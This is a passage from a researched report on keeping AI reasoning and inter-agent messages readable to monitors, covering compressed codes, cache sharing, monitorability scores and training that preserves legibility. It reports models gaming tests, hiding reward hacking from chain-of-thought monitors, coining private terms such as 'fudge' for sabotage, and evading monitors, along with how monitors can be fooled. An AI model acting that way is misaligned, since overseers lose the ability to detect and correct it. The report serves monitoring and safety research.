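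Strict formats can reduce accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that merely asking for JSON made little difference, but forcing every token to fit JSON's grammar lowered one model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and another's by 25.3. In *Notation Matters* (2026), TOON, a more compact replacement for JSON, saved up to 18% of tokens but lowered accuracy by about nine points. Plain language can also use fewer tokens than a structured format. In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), models that requested tools in ordinary sentences used 25.2% fewer, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the structured format.

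A structured log shows what each agent did and on what evidence. An auditor can also follow a request from agent to agent if each message records its sender, its recipient, the time and the message it answers, as in a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But Huang and colleagues deliberately keep private reasoning out of the shared history in their format. An auditor who wants to know why an agent acted needs its chain of thought, which the designer has to store separately.

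### Compressed text codes

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to write for another model, mix languages freely and replace phrases with symbols. One long court judgment became a page of Chinese and English fragments, with Greek letters for the parties and a picture of a house for the disputed home. Two agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro used 39% fewer tokens with this shorthand and kept 96.6% of their score. A Gemini agent working with a GPT-5.4 agent used 44% fewer and kept 99.7%. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the shorthand than from the original text, but Gemini's accuracy held up.

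Models other than the one that wrote the code can read it, so a monitor might be able to as well. On one reading test, six models kept at least 95% of their accuracy with GPT-5.4's code, but only 74% to 81% with code from the Chinese model Kimi. Reading the code can also take extra reasoning, which offsets some of the savings. DeepSeek's model needed more than five times as many reasoning tokens to answer from Kimi's code as from the original.

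A readable summary may work nearly as well as the code. In a test of agents' memory for long conversations, Zhu and colleagues measured 64.8% accuracy with the full text, 62.5% with the code and 61.1% with a summary about as long as the code. The code had a clearer advantage over summaries when the text was compressed more heavily.

In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) let agents invent their own symbol systems. The agents proposed languages and tried them on problems, and the procedure kept the languages that produced correct answers in few tokens. Agents using the resulting languages generated three to six times fewer tokens than with an ordinary chain of thought, not counting the tokens needed to read the rules. Each language comes with a card that lists its symbols and explains how to use them. An auditor with the right card could decode much of the text, but the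 languages change from one generation to the next, so the designer would have to keep every version of the card.

### One handover in three forms

Suppose the school from the notebooks example uses two agents, one for orders and one for payments. The supplier has charged the 6-euro delivery fee twice, and the orders agent passes the invoice to the payments agent. The messages below are invented, and the token counts are estimates.

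| Form | Message | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | Please pay the invoice from Miller Stationery for the school's 18 notebooks. The invoice is for 66 euros, but we owe 60, because the supplier charged for delivery twice. I wrote to them on Monday and have had no reply. Pay 60 euros now and hold back the other 6 until they answer. Don't pay more than 60 without asking the school office. | 80 |
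| Structured | ACTION: pay Miller Stationery 60 euros, hold 6; above 60, ask school office. STATE: invoice 66 for 18 notebooks, delivery charged twice; wrote Monday, no reply. | 40 |
| Compact code | pay MillerSt inv 18nb: 66→60 (deliv×2). msg Mon, ∅. 60 now, 6 hold. max60 !office | 35 |

An auditor can reconstruct the payment, the reason for it, the attempt to settle the dispute and the spending limit from either of the first two messages. The auditor can recover the amounts and probably the double charge from the code. But "∅" could mean that the supplier did not reply or that the agent's message failed to send. "!office" could mean "be sure to ask the office" or, as in many programming languages, "not the office". If the second agent later pays 66 euros without asking anyone, the auditor can't tell whether it followed its instructions.

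The code has about a quarter as many characters as the plain message but more than 40% as many tokens, because its unusual strings take more tokens per character. Suppose agents send a million such messages, reread each one ten times, and pay 10 dollars per million tokens for both reading and writing. Switching from plain language to the structured form would save 4,400 dollars, and switching from that to the code would save only another 550. Longer documents leave more room for compression, but a designer should compare a code with a concise readable message rather than a rambling one.

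### Passing on internal state

Agents can also exchange numbers instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on such methods. Some methods send the vectors a model uses to represent words, some send the output of its layers, and many send the numbers stored in its key-value cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how this last method works. At each layer, the system joins the sender's cache to the receiver's and renumbers the positions, so the receiver continues as if it had already read the sender's text. This works directly only when both agents run the same model. Otherwise, they need a trained adapter to translate between the models.

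Agents can communicate much more efficiently without text. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that exchanged caches used 59.4% to 87.9% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text. In *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), an adapter was 8.5 times faster than text for agents that had read different material.

But caches are large. If a cache takes up 150 kilobytes per token, the cache for 10,000 tokens is 1.5 gigabytes, while the text itself is about 40 kilobytes. Sending that cache takes 1.2 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection and two minutes over a 100-megabit one. Liu therefore says the method is worth using only if it saves more time than the transfer and any translation take.

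In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether agents use what the caches contain. In one test, only the sender saw a list of four made-up names and their code words, and the receiver had to match a word to its name. One model was right every time with the sender's cache, but only 23% to 25% of the time with a cache that lacked the answer, which is about what guessing would achieve. But on standard tests that the receiver could solve alone, it scored at most 2.8 points higher with the right cache than with one from a different problem. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong problem's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

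So an agent may benefit from receiving some cache without using anything specific in it. A designer should run this swap before giving up a readable log for better scores. The swap also showed that receivers given the cache for the wrong list usually answered from that list. A faulty or tampered cache could mislead an agent in the same way, and nothing written in the log would show it.

### Ordinary words with private meanings

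Agents can also become hard to understand while writing plain English. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running the model Qwen called the objects "red" or "green" without having any colour information. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups, even after the researchers matched objects across groups to maximise agreement.

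In a simulated town, agents called a claim a "clean null" if they had tested it properly and found no effect. One agent then made the term a result code in a grading tool. A person reading the log would understand both words but would still need to find out what the tool counted as a proper test. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a more worrying case in which a single model, OpenAI's o3, consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its chain of thought, so a monitor looking for talk of sabotage could have missed it.

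Two papers give reasons for caution about such results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models in an earlier naming game may have reproduced their training data rather than formed a convention. Training data could explain why Qwen agents chose colour words, but not so easily why each group assigned them differently. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) predicts that meanings will build up less steadily among agents than among people, because agents have fixed weights and remember little between conversations.

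Words can spread without agreement on what they mean. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analysed 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Fashions in names are weak evidence about meanings, but they suggest that a glossary of agents' terms could soon be out of date.

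### What a system designer can choose

The simplest policy is to require plain or concisely structured text and to allow exceptions only where measurements show a real gain. This uses some extra tokens and time, and agents that learn together may still drift away from readable language, as the 2017 negotiators did. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a training method, Optima, that rewards readable messages along with accuracy and low token use.

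Logging messages is much cheaper than monitoring them. A million messages of 500 tokens each take up about two gigabytes as text, but a monitor that reads them all at 10 dollars per million tokens costs 5,000 dollars. To catch changes of meaning, the log should also record what each agent did after each message. *Verifiable Semantics* proposes testing a term by having agents apply it to the same events, approving it only if they mostly agree, and repeating the test later. In fine-tuned language models, this reduced disagreement by 51%. But agents can agree on a meaning that no person would guess, so people should take the test too.

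A designer who uses a code or internal state can have a model translate the messages back into text. The designer needs to test the translations on facts the translator can't guess, such as the made-up names in the cache experiment, because the translator may fill gaps with something plausible. Both the translations and the tests cost money. Translating a message from the payment code into plain language takes about 80 tokens, while using the code saved 45, so the code saves money only if agents reread the message often or the designer translates only a sample.

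Liu suggests a compromise in which agents send a short readable message alongside the internal state. The system would have to tie the two together securely, and even then an agent could send a harmless message with a harmful internal state. Liu prefers internal state only for closely linked agents with compatible models, when speed is critical and no user needs to see the message. When people have to oversee the work or the agents belong to different organisations, Liu prefers plain language.

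Customers can't tell from an agent's answers which method a company uses. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose whether their agents exchange internal state, store shared memories in it or receive parts of each other's caches. Reporting opaque serial depth alone would not be enough, because sharing caches may let agents communicate unseen while adding little to that depth.

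## Measure whether the reasoning is still readable

An AI model's answers can stay just as good while its reasoning shrinks to fragments or its agents switch to a private code. Users will not complain, so someone with access to the raw text has to look for the change. Nobody can read all of that text. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, puts the reasoning from one safety evaluation of an Anthropic model at about 100 million tokens, which would take a full-time reader more than two years. Developers and outside testers therefore rely on tests they can repeat on each new model.

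### Whether a weaker model can follow the text

One way to test legibility is to give a stronger model's reasoning to a weaker model and see whether it helps. The tester chooses problems that the stronger model solves and the weaker one mostly fails, removes the final answer from the reasoning, and counts how many problems the weaker model can now solve. Suppose the weaker model solves 20 out of 100 on its own, 80 with the reasoning of last year's model, and 50 with the reasoning of this year's. The new reasoning is less useful to the weaker model, either because it is harder to follow or it leaves out steps.

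A good score with a model as the reader doesn't show that people can read the text. The shorthand that Zhu and colleagues tested, for example, was harder for students than for Gemini. If the tester upgrades the reader model every year, the score may rise while the text becomes harder for people. It is safer to keep the same reader model and have people check a small sample.

The weaker model may also score well without following the reasoning. If the text about the school notebooks ends with "54 plus 6", the model only has to add two numbers. Testers can guard against this by cutting the text off earlier, or by changing a number in the middle to see whether the model detects the change.

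### OpenAI's monitorability score

A safety team needs to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals misconduct, even if some steps are obscure. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, measures this with a score that depends on both the model and the monitor, since a better monitor can extract more information from the same text.

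The score is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) times the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone (the true negative rate). A monitor that flags 90% of the misconduct and leaves 80% of the innocent runs alone scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The table compares this monitor with three useless ones on 1,000 invented runs, 10 of which contain misconduct.

| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score | Accuracy |
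|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Reads the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 80% |

The score multiplies the share of misconduct caught by the share of innocent runs cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Accuracy would rank a monitor that flags nothing first, because misconduct is rare. Guan and colleagues also reject F1, a common measure that combines the share of misconduct caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor catches 0.99 of misconduct and clears 0.99 of innocent runs, its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs contain misconduct but 0.66 when one in a hundred does, so a better-behaved model would look harder to monitor. The product of the two rates is 0.98 in both cases.

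To calculate the score, testers have to know what the model really did. OpenAI uses three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** Testers run a task with and without a change, such as a warning that the model will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then does worse, the monitor should find signs of the warning's influence in the reasoning.
- **Process:** Testers choose problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of those solutions in the text.
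- **Outcome:** The result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the checks, the model must have cheated.

OpenAI's set has 13 such evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

A monitor can score fairly high and still raise many false alarms. The last monitor in the table flags 9 of the 10 bad runs but also 198 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is real. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) avoids this problem because it fixes the false alarm rate first. The monitor gives each run a probability between 0 and 1, and METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. METR can then compare how often the monitor catches agents that were also doing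 a secret side task.

An average score can also hide a serious weakness. OpenAI's models did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell when a model is trying to please the user. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open*, by outside researchers who used the released tests, describes further problems, many of which Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a model can do without writing

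No-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. Testers can express it as a time horizon, which is the length of the longest problems the model can solve when it has to answer immediately. They measure a problem's length by estimating how long it would take a skilled person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier solved only problems that would take such students 6 minutes at most.

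This measure gives early warning because a model may be able to leave out steps long before it does. If the horizon is 6 minutes, there is some reason to expect that a plan that would take a person half an hour to think through will leave traces in the text. If the horizon is 40 minutes, there is much less reason to expect this.

But human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Long multiplication is slow for a person but involves no planning, and a model may remember the solution to a well-known problem. A horizon measured on competition mathematics may also be weak evidence of a model's ability to deceive a colleague over several days, which requires reacting to events. And a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning may still write it out.

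### Whether a model can control what it writes

A model that can control what its reasoning text says could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability measures how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. OpenAI's test set, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with such an instruction. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid words that matter to the problem, or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that comply.

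In March 2026, the 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had often understood the instruction, since many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning lowered the score. A small open model's score fell more than tenfold during one run of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Following an instruction is different from choosing to hide something, so the score can mislead in either direction. A model that reasons in lowercase when told to is no harder to monitor as a result, and one that fails to do so might still be good at avoiding a single revealing word.

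The results also depend on which models testers include. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any model that was current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when it came out because the test did not exist yet. The low scores from March therefore did not describe the whole industry.

### How much hidden depth a design allows

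Before training a model, developers can work out its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the network as a circuit of simple operations and calculate an upper limit on the length of the longest path through it between one written token and the next.

The limit shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but not how much a trained model does, which can differ greatly between two models of equal depth. The count also restarts at each written token, which makes sense only if people can understand the tokens. If the smallest Gemma 3 model, with its limit of 4,490 steps, wrote 20,000 tokens in a code nobody understood, its chain of hidden steps could reach 20,000 × 4,490, or about 90 million, but the official figure would still be 4,490.

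### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

In OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, most of the leading models tested were fairly easy to monitor, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that such early gains depend heavily on the training data, especially its diversity, so two runs at one company are weak evidence about training elsewhere.

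A larger model can do more of its thinking within each forward pass, so less of it may appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor. It called the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI began reporting controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April 2026 it released many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of older models, as far back as o3. These results provide a baseline for later models, but outsiders cannot repeat every test because some use private data.

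*Loss of Oversight*, published in May by AISI's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. Taylor said at the time that, in his personal view, oversight was "pretty decent", adding "Not great, not terrible". He thought AIs that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught.

Astra's results in September were much worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the two models wrote about the same amount. The gap is therefore not explained by Astra's brevity alone, although short reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

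Controllability also rose sharply. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra reportedly complied with instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 1.7% for two predecessors. This comparison again uses texts of similar length because shorter texts are easier to control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" but did not define the limit.

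The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than the version before it. In December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade monitors that read only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these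 trends will reverse by themselves.

The models' awareness of being tested makes all these results harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less when they knew a monitor was present. A model may therefore score differently on a test it recognises than it would in normal use, and comparisons between generations become less reliable if newer models recognise tests more often.

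### Why the measures are getting worse

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how each stage of development affects no-CoT capability and controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

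The problem found in pretraining is the hardest to avoid, because developers judge a pretrained model by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that, after further training, models with lower perplexity can also do more without a chain of thought.

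A model that predicts text better has probably learned to work out more within a single pass, which would explain the link. Part of the link may come from size, because larger models tend to predict better and also have more layers. In either case, developers can get more hidden reasoning without wanting it, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In the evidence from March, it sharply reduced controllability in a small model trained only on mathematics, but in the evidence from November, it could increase controllability. The effect may depend on the training tasks. Training with many detailed instructions could plausibly teach a model to follow them in its reasoning too, while training on mathematics alone would not.

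OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater ability and denies that recurrent depth caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this leaves out the pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. A company could test the effect of those examples by retraining a model without them. If greater ability is the main cause, the same decline should appear in every company's models as they improve, whatever users want to read.

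### Private vocabulary

Some reasoning has become strange as well as short. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reads raw reasoning as part of his job. In a podcast summarised by Techno 之王, he described words that became far more common during training than they are in ordinary English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". He estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning a third of the time, and he could not tell what they meant in the rest. In one case, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared partway through a mathematics problem, and the model then continued with the mathematics.

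Other words were easier to interpret. "Craft" seemed to mark the move from private reasoning to the text for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". Capitalized "Myself" referred to the particular copy of the model that was running. Asking a model in chat about its use of "illusions" did not produce a definition, only a denial that it had used the word.

Schoen's explanation is that shorthand develops because nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English. This explains why odd words survive, but it doesn't explain why those particular words spread or show whether they contribute to the computation.

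A developer can track such words by counting them at each stage of training and asking several readers what the words mean in a sample of passages. If the readers disagree about a word, it has probably lost its public meaning. Counting alone would miss a familiar word with a new meaning, such as o3's "fudge" for sabotage. A drop in the count can also be falsely reassuring. Apollo found that early in training, models wrote a lot about what would earn a high score. Later they wrote much less about it, although their behaviour followed the scoring even more closely.

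Odd vocabulary is dangerous only if it hides something a monitor needs. Guan and colleagues argue that their score accounts for this, because it would fall if strange wording hid the property the monitor was looking for. That argument holds for the kinds of misconduct in the tests, but someone investigating an incident may need to know something that no test covered.

Users are unlikely to see any of this. Techno 之王 also describes a paper that compared raw reasoning with the summaries shown to users. Where a model had written that a task was annoying, the summary replaced this with excitement about the challenge.

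### Whether the text was ever the real reasoning

These efforts may seem misplaced if the written reasoning was never the real computation. A model computes in numbers, and its text is only one product of that work. It can follow a hint and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Researchers also lack a good account of how text affects the later computation, which they would need to prove that the written steps produced an answer. On this view, the text never showed how the model reached its answers, so little is lost if it becomes unreadable.

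Guan and colleagues accept that the chain of thought is incomplete, but reply that so is everything else a monitor can observe, including an agent's actions or its internal activity at one layer. A monitor only has to predict the behaviour it is looking for, so incomplete evidence can still be useful. Monitors that read the chain of thought predict that behaviour much better than monitors that read only actions, which would be hard to explain if the text were unrelated to what the model was about to do.

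Results on hard tasks provide further support. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* reports an experiment that repeated earlier work by Emmons and colleagues with eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required real computation, they had to write that computation out.

The reply is convincing for models that need the text, but it applies to fewer tasks as models get better at working without a chain of thought. Astra may easily make silent use of a hint that a 2025 model could use only by writing out its reasoning. Researchers therefore have to repeat these experiments with every generation, using harder hints. If reading the chain of thought ever stopped improving a monitor's predictions for some model, the objection would be correct for that model.

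### Reading the measures together

A safety lead who tracks only one of these measures can easily draw the wrong conclusion. The table gives a likely interpretation of several changes between one model and the next. These interpretations apply if the tasks, the weaker reader and the monitor stay the same, and the tester compares texts of similar length.

| What changes | Likely meaning | What to check next |
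|---|---|---|
| The weaker reader does worse, but monitorability holds | The text is harder to follow but still reveals the misconduct tested | Have people read a sample, and test other kinds of misconduct |
| Monitorability falls, but the weaker reader does as well as before | The text is clear but leaves out what matters | Look at each test separately |
| No-CoT capability rises, but monitorability holds | The model could write less but mostly doesn't yet | Use harder tasks and shorter limits on reasoning |
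| Controllability rises, but monitorability holds | The model could shape its text if it had a reason to | Test whether it does so without instructions |
| Opaque serial depth rises, and nothing else changes | The design has room that training has not yet used | Repeat the tests after more training |

Detecting small changes requires large samples. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 cases of misconduct with one model and 80 of 100 with the next, the difference is only about twice its standard error, and chance could still account for it. With 400 cases each, the same difference would be about four times its standard error. Cases of misconduct become harder to collect as models behave better in tests. OpenAI therefore includes tests that don't involve misconduct, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem a model used, but it is unclear how well these predict whether a monitor will catch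 real misconduct.

Most of these tests require the raw reasoning, so anyone outside the company depends on what it publishes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers give third parties access and report four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misconduct monitors detect, and how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

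## Train and build models so that the reasoning stays readable

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls it a "happy accident" that models mostly reason in understandable language. Tests on recent models suggest that this tendency is weakening. A developer who wants to preserve it can start with the training signal, which is easiest to change, and then turn to the display, further training and the design of the next model. The developer also needs a fallback in case these measures fail.

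### Keep graders away from the reasoning

While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, the model learned to cheat on coding tasks by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the tests skip themselves. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model exploits a flaw in the scoring. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to detect these hacks. GPT-4o caught 95% of them when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only that model's actions and outputs.

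If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, developers may want to penalise the model for writing one. Baker and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a less advanced model. The model had to repair small programs and earned its reward when all the tests passed. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, but the model was still able to do so. The researchers could detect cheating by undoing the model's edits to the tests and running them again.

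Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more, and GPT-4o could recognise nearly all the cheating from the reasoning alone. When the researchers added the penalty, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate. The model was rewarded for passing the tests and penalised for what it wrote, so it could earn the reward and avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

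Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's visible thoughts. In the passage that Cheng quotes, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

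If signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. A safety team that monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, because the hacks it could find there would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those the reasoning didn't reveal would have risen from 11 to 46.

Training pressure on reasoning does not always have this effect, and earlier studies disagreed about how often it does. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework that compares what training rewards in the output with what it rewards in the written reasoning. The risk is greatest when the two conflict, for example when a model can pass the tests only by using a trick but loses points if its reasoning mentions the trick. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language probably caused little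 conflict, because few solutions depend on switching languages.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could not say how much this had changed the model's reasoning. OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident, which affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A policy against grading the reasoning is therefore not enough, and the training software should remove the reasoning before any grader receives the response. Engineers can test this by planting a distinctive phrase in the reasoning and searching the graders' inputs for it.

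This takes almost no computing, but the developer gives up a tool that worked well early in OpenAI's experiment. Some pressure may also remain. Baker and colleagues point out that repairing only the flaws a monitor finds may favour hacks that the monitor can't see, though they had found no evidence of this.

### Separate private reasoning from the text users see

Users who want to read raw reasoning can inadvertently make it less useful. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model may go over facts about the substance before refusing. A company that displays this reasoning has to keep such facts out of it, and may train the model not to write them. The model could then learn to leave out harmful intentions as well. A company that wanted to please most of its customers might also train away rude remarks, even though some Gemini users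 valued seeing when the model thought they were wrong.

With o1, OpenAI took the alternative approach of leaving the reasoning ungraded and showing users a separate summary. OpenAI compares such reasoning to a person's private thoughts. Older chat models had no separate place to reason, so when a user asked one to "think step by step", its reasoning had to follow all the rules for its answers.

For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, does not recommend publishing raw reasoning. The Forum says in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should be free to keep reasoning faithful without outside pressure to clean it up.

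So if users lose interest in raw reasoning, that may remove one threat to it, because a company has little reason to polish text that nobody reads. This argument rests on experiments with automated graders, not on training with users' ratings, but ratings that depend on the reasoning would put the same kind of pressure on it.

Hiding the reasoning from customers doesn't address the other threats. OpenAI and Anthropic were both withholding raw reasoning from customers when they accidentally exposed it to their own graders, and the pressure to save tokens is the same whether or not anyone reads them. Hiding the reasoning also keeps outsiders from noticing when it becomes strange, which DeepSeek's users were able to do.

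Even when a model's reasoning and answer are separate texts, training on one can affect the other. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* shows that training a model against a monitor that sees only the outputs can still make the model's reasoning less open. First, the same weights produce both texts, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning. Second, the answer follows from the reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, and training strengthens both.

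One remedy is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer. Another is to apply the penalty only to the answer's tokens. In two of three settings, these remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor than regular training did, and the models did their tasks at least as well. The remedies were less successful in the third setting, so a developer should still test the reasoning after any training that penalises outputs.

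### Train for readability itself

These precautions prevent some damage but do not repair reasoning that has already become less readable. Repairing it would require training the model to write its reasoning more clearly or more completely, without teaching it to write reasoning just to satisfy the monitor.

OpenAI researchers made an early attempt at this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. The prover was sometimes rewarded for convincing the verifier with a correct solution and sometimes for convincing it with a wrong one. The verifier then learned from the wrong ones. Over several rounds, the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correctness also became easier for people to check in limited time. However, the prover gained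 less accuracy than a model trained only for correct answers.

This game trained a model to write solutions for a reader to check. If a developer used it on private reasoning, the model would be rewarded for convincing a monitor. Similar pressure led OpenAI's coding model to hide its cheating, so the method is better suited to final answers and summaries.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for how well it predicts the model's own output. Their method works as follows:

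1. The model responds to the same question n times, each time with a reasoning text z and an output o.
2. For each output, the method calculates how probable it is after its own reasoning.
3. It then calculates how probable the same output is on average across all n reasoning texts.
4. The reasoning earns more the further the first probability exceeds the second.

The reward for the i-th response is:

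rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the question, |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens, and π is the probability the model assigns to an output given a question and a reasoning text. The average reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the question already reveals.

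Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a laptop has any faults, and the assistant reasons and answers four times. In one reasoning text, it plans to mention the weak battery, and the answer that does so has a probability of 0.8 after that text. The same answer has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the other three texts, so the average across all four is 0.4. The answer is twice as likely after its own reasoning as on average, which gives a reward of one bit before dividing by length. If the reasoning had been so vague that the answer was equally likely after all four texts, the reward would have been zero.

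A model could also score well by inventing a code, such as by writing "vantage" whenever it was about to mention a fault and "marinade" whenever it was about to hide one. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far the model's outputs after a given text may differ from the original model's. The model then loses points for giving an old word a new meaning. The method also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of the texts, so training improves the worst ones.

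An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), used the same measure alongside a penalty from a monitor. The new method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues argue that it therefore doesn't expose the model to a particular monitor it could evade. A text that states a plan to cheat can get as much reward as one that states a plan to solve the task honestly, while a text that leaves out the plan gets less in either case.

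### Results on three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. The first was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning had been compressed by a length penalty. On a set of difficult science questions, this had lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage, as rated by another model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

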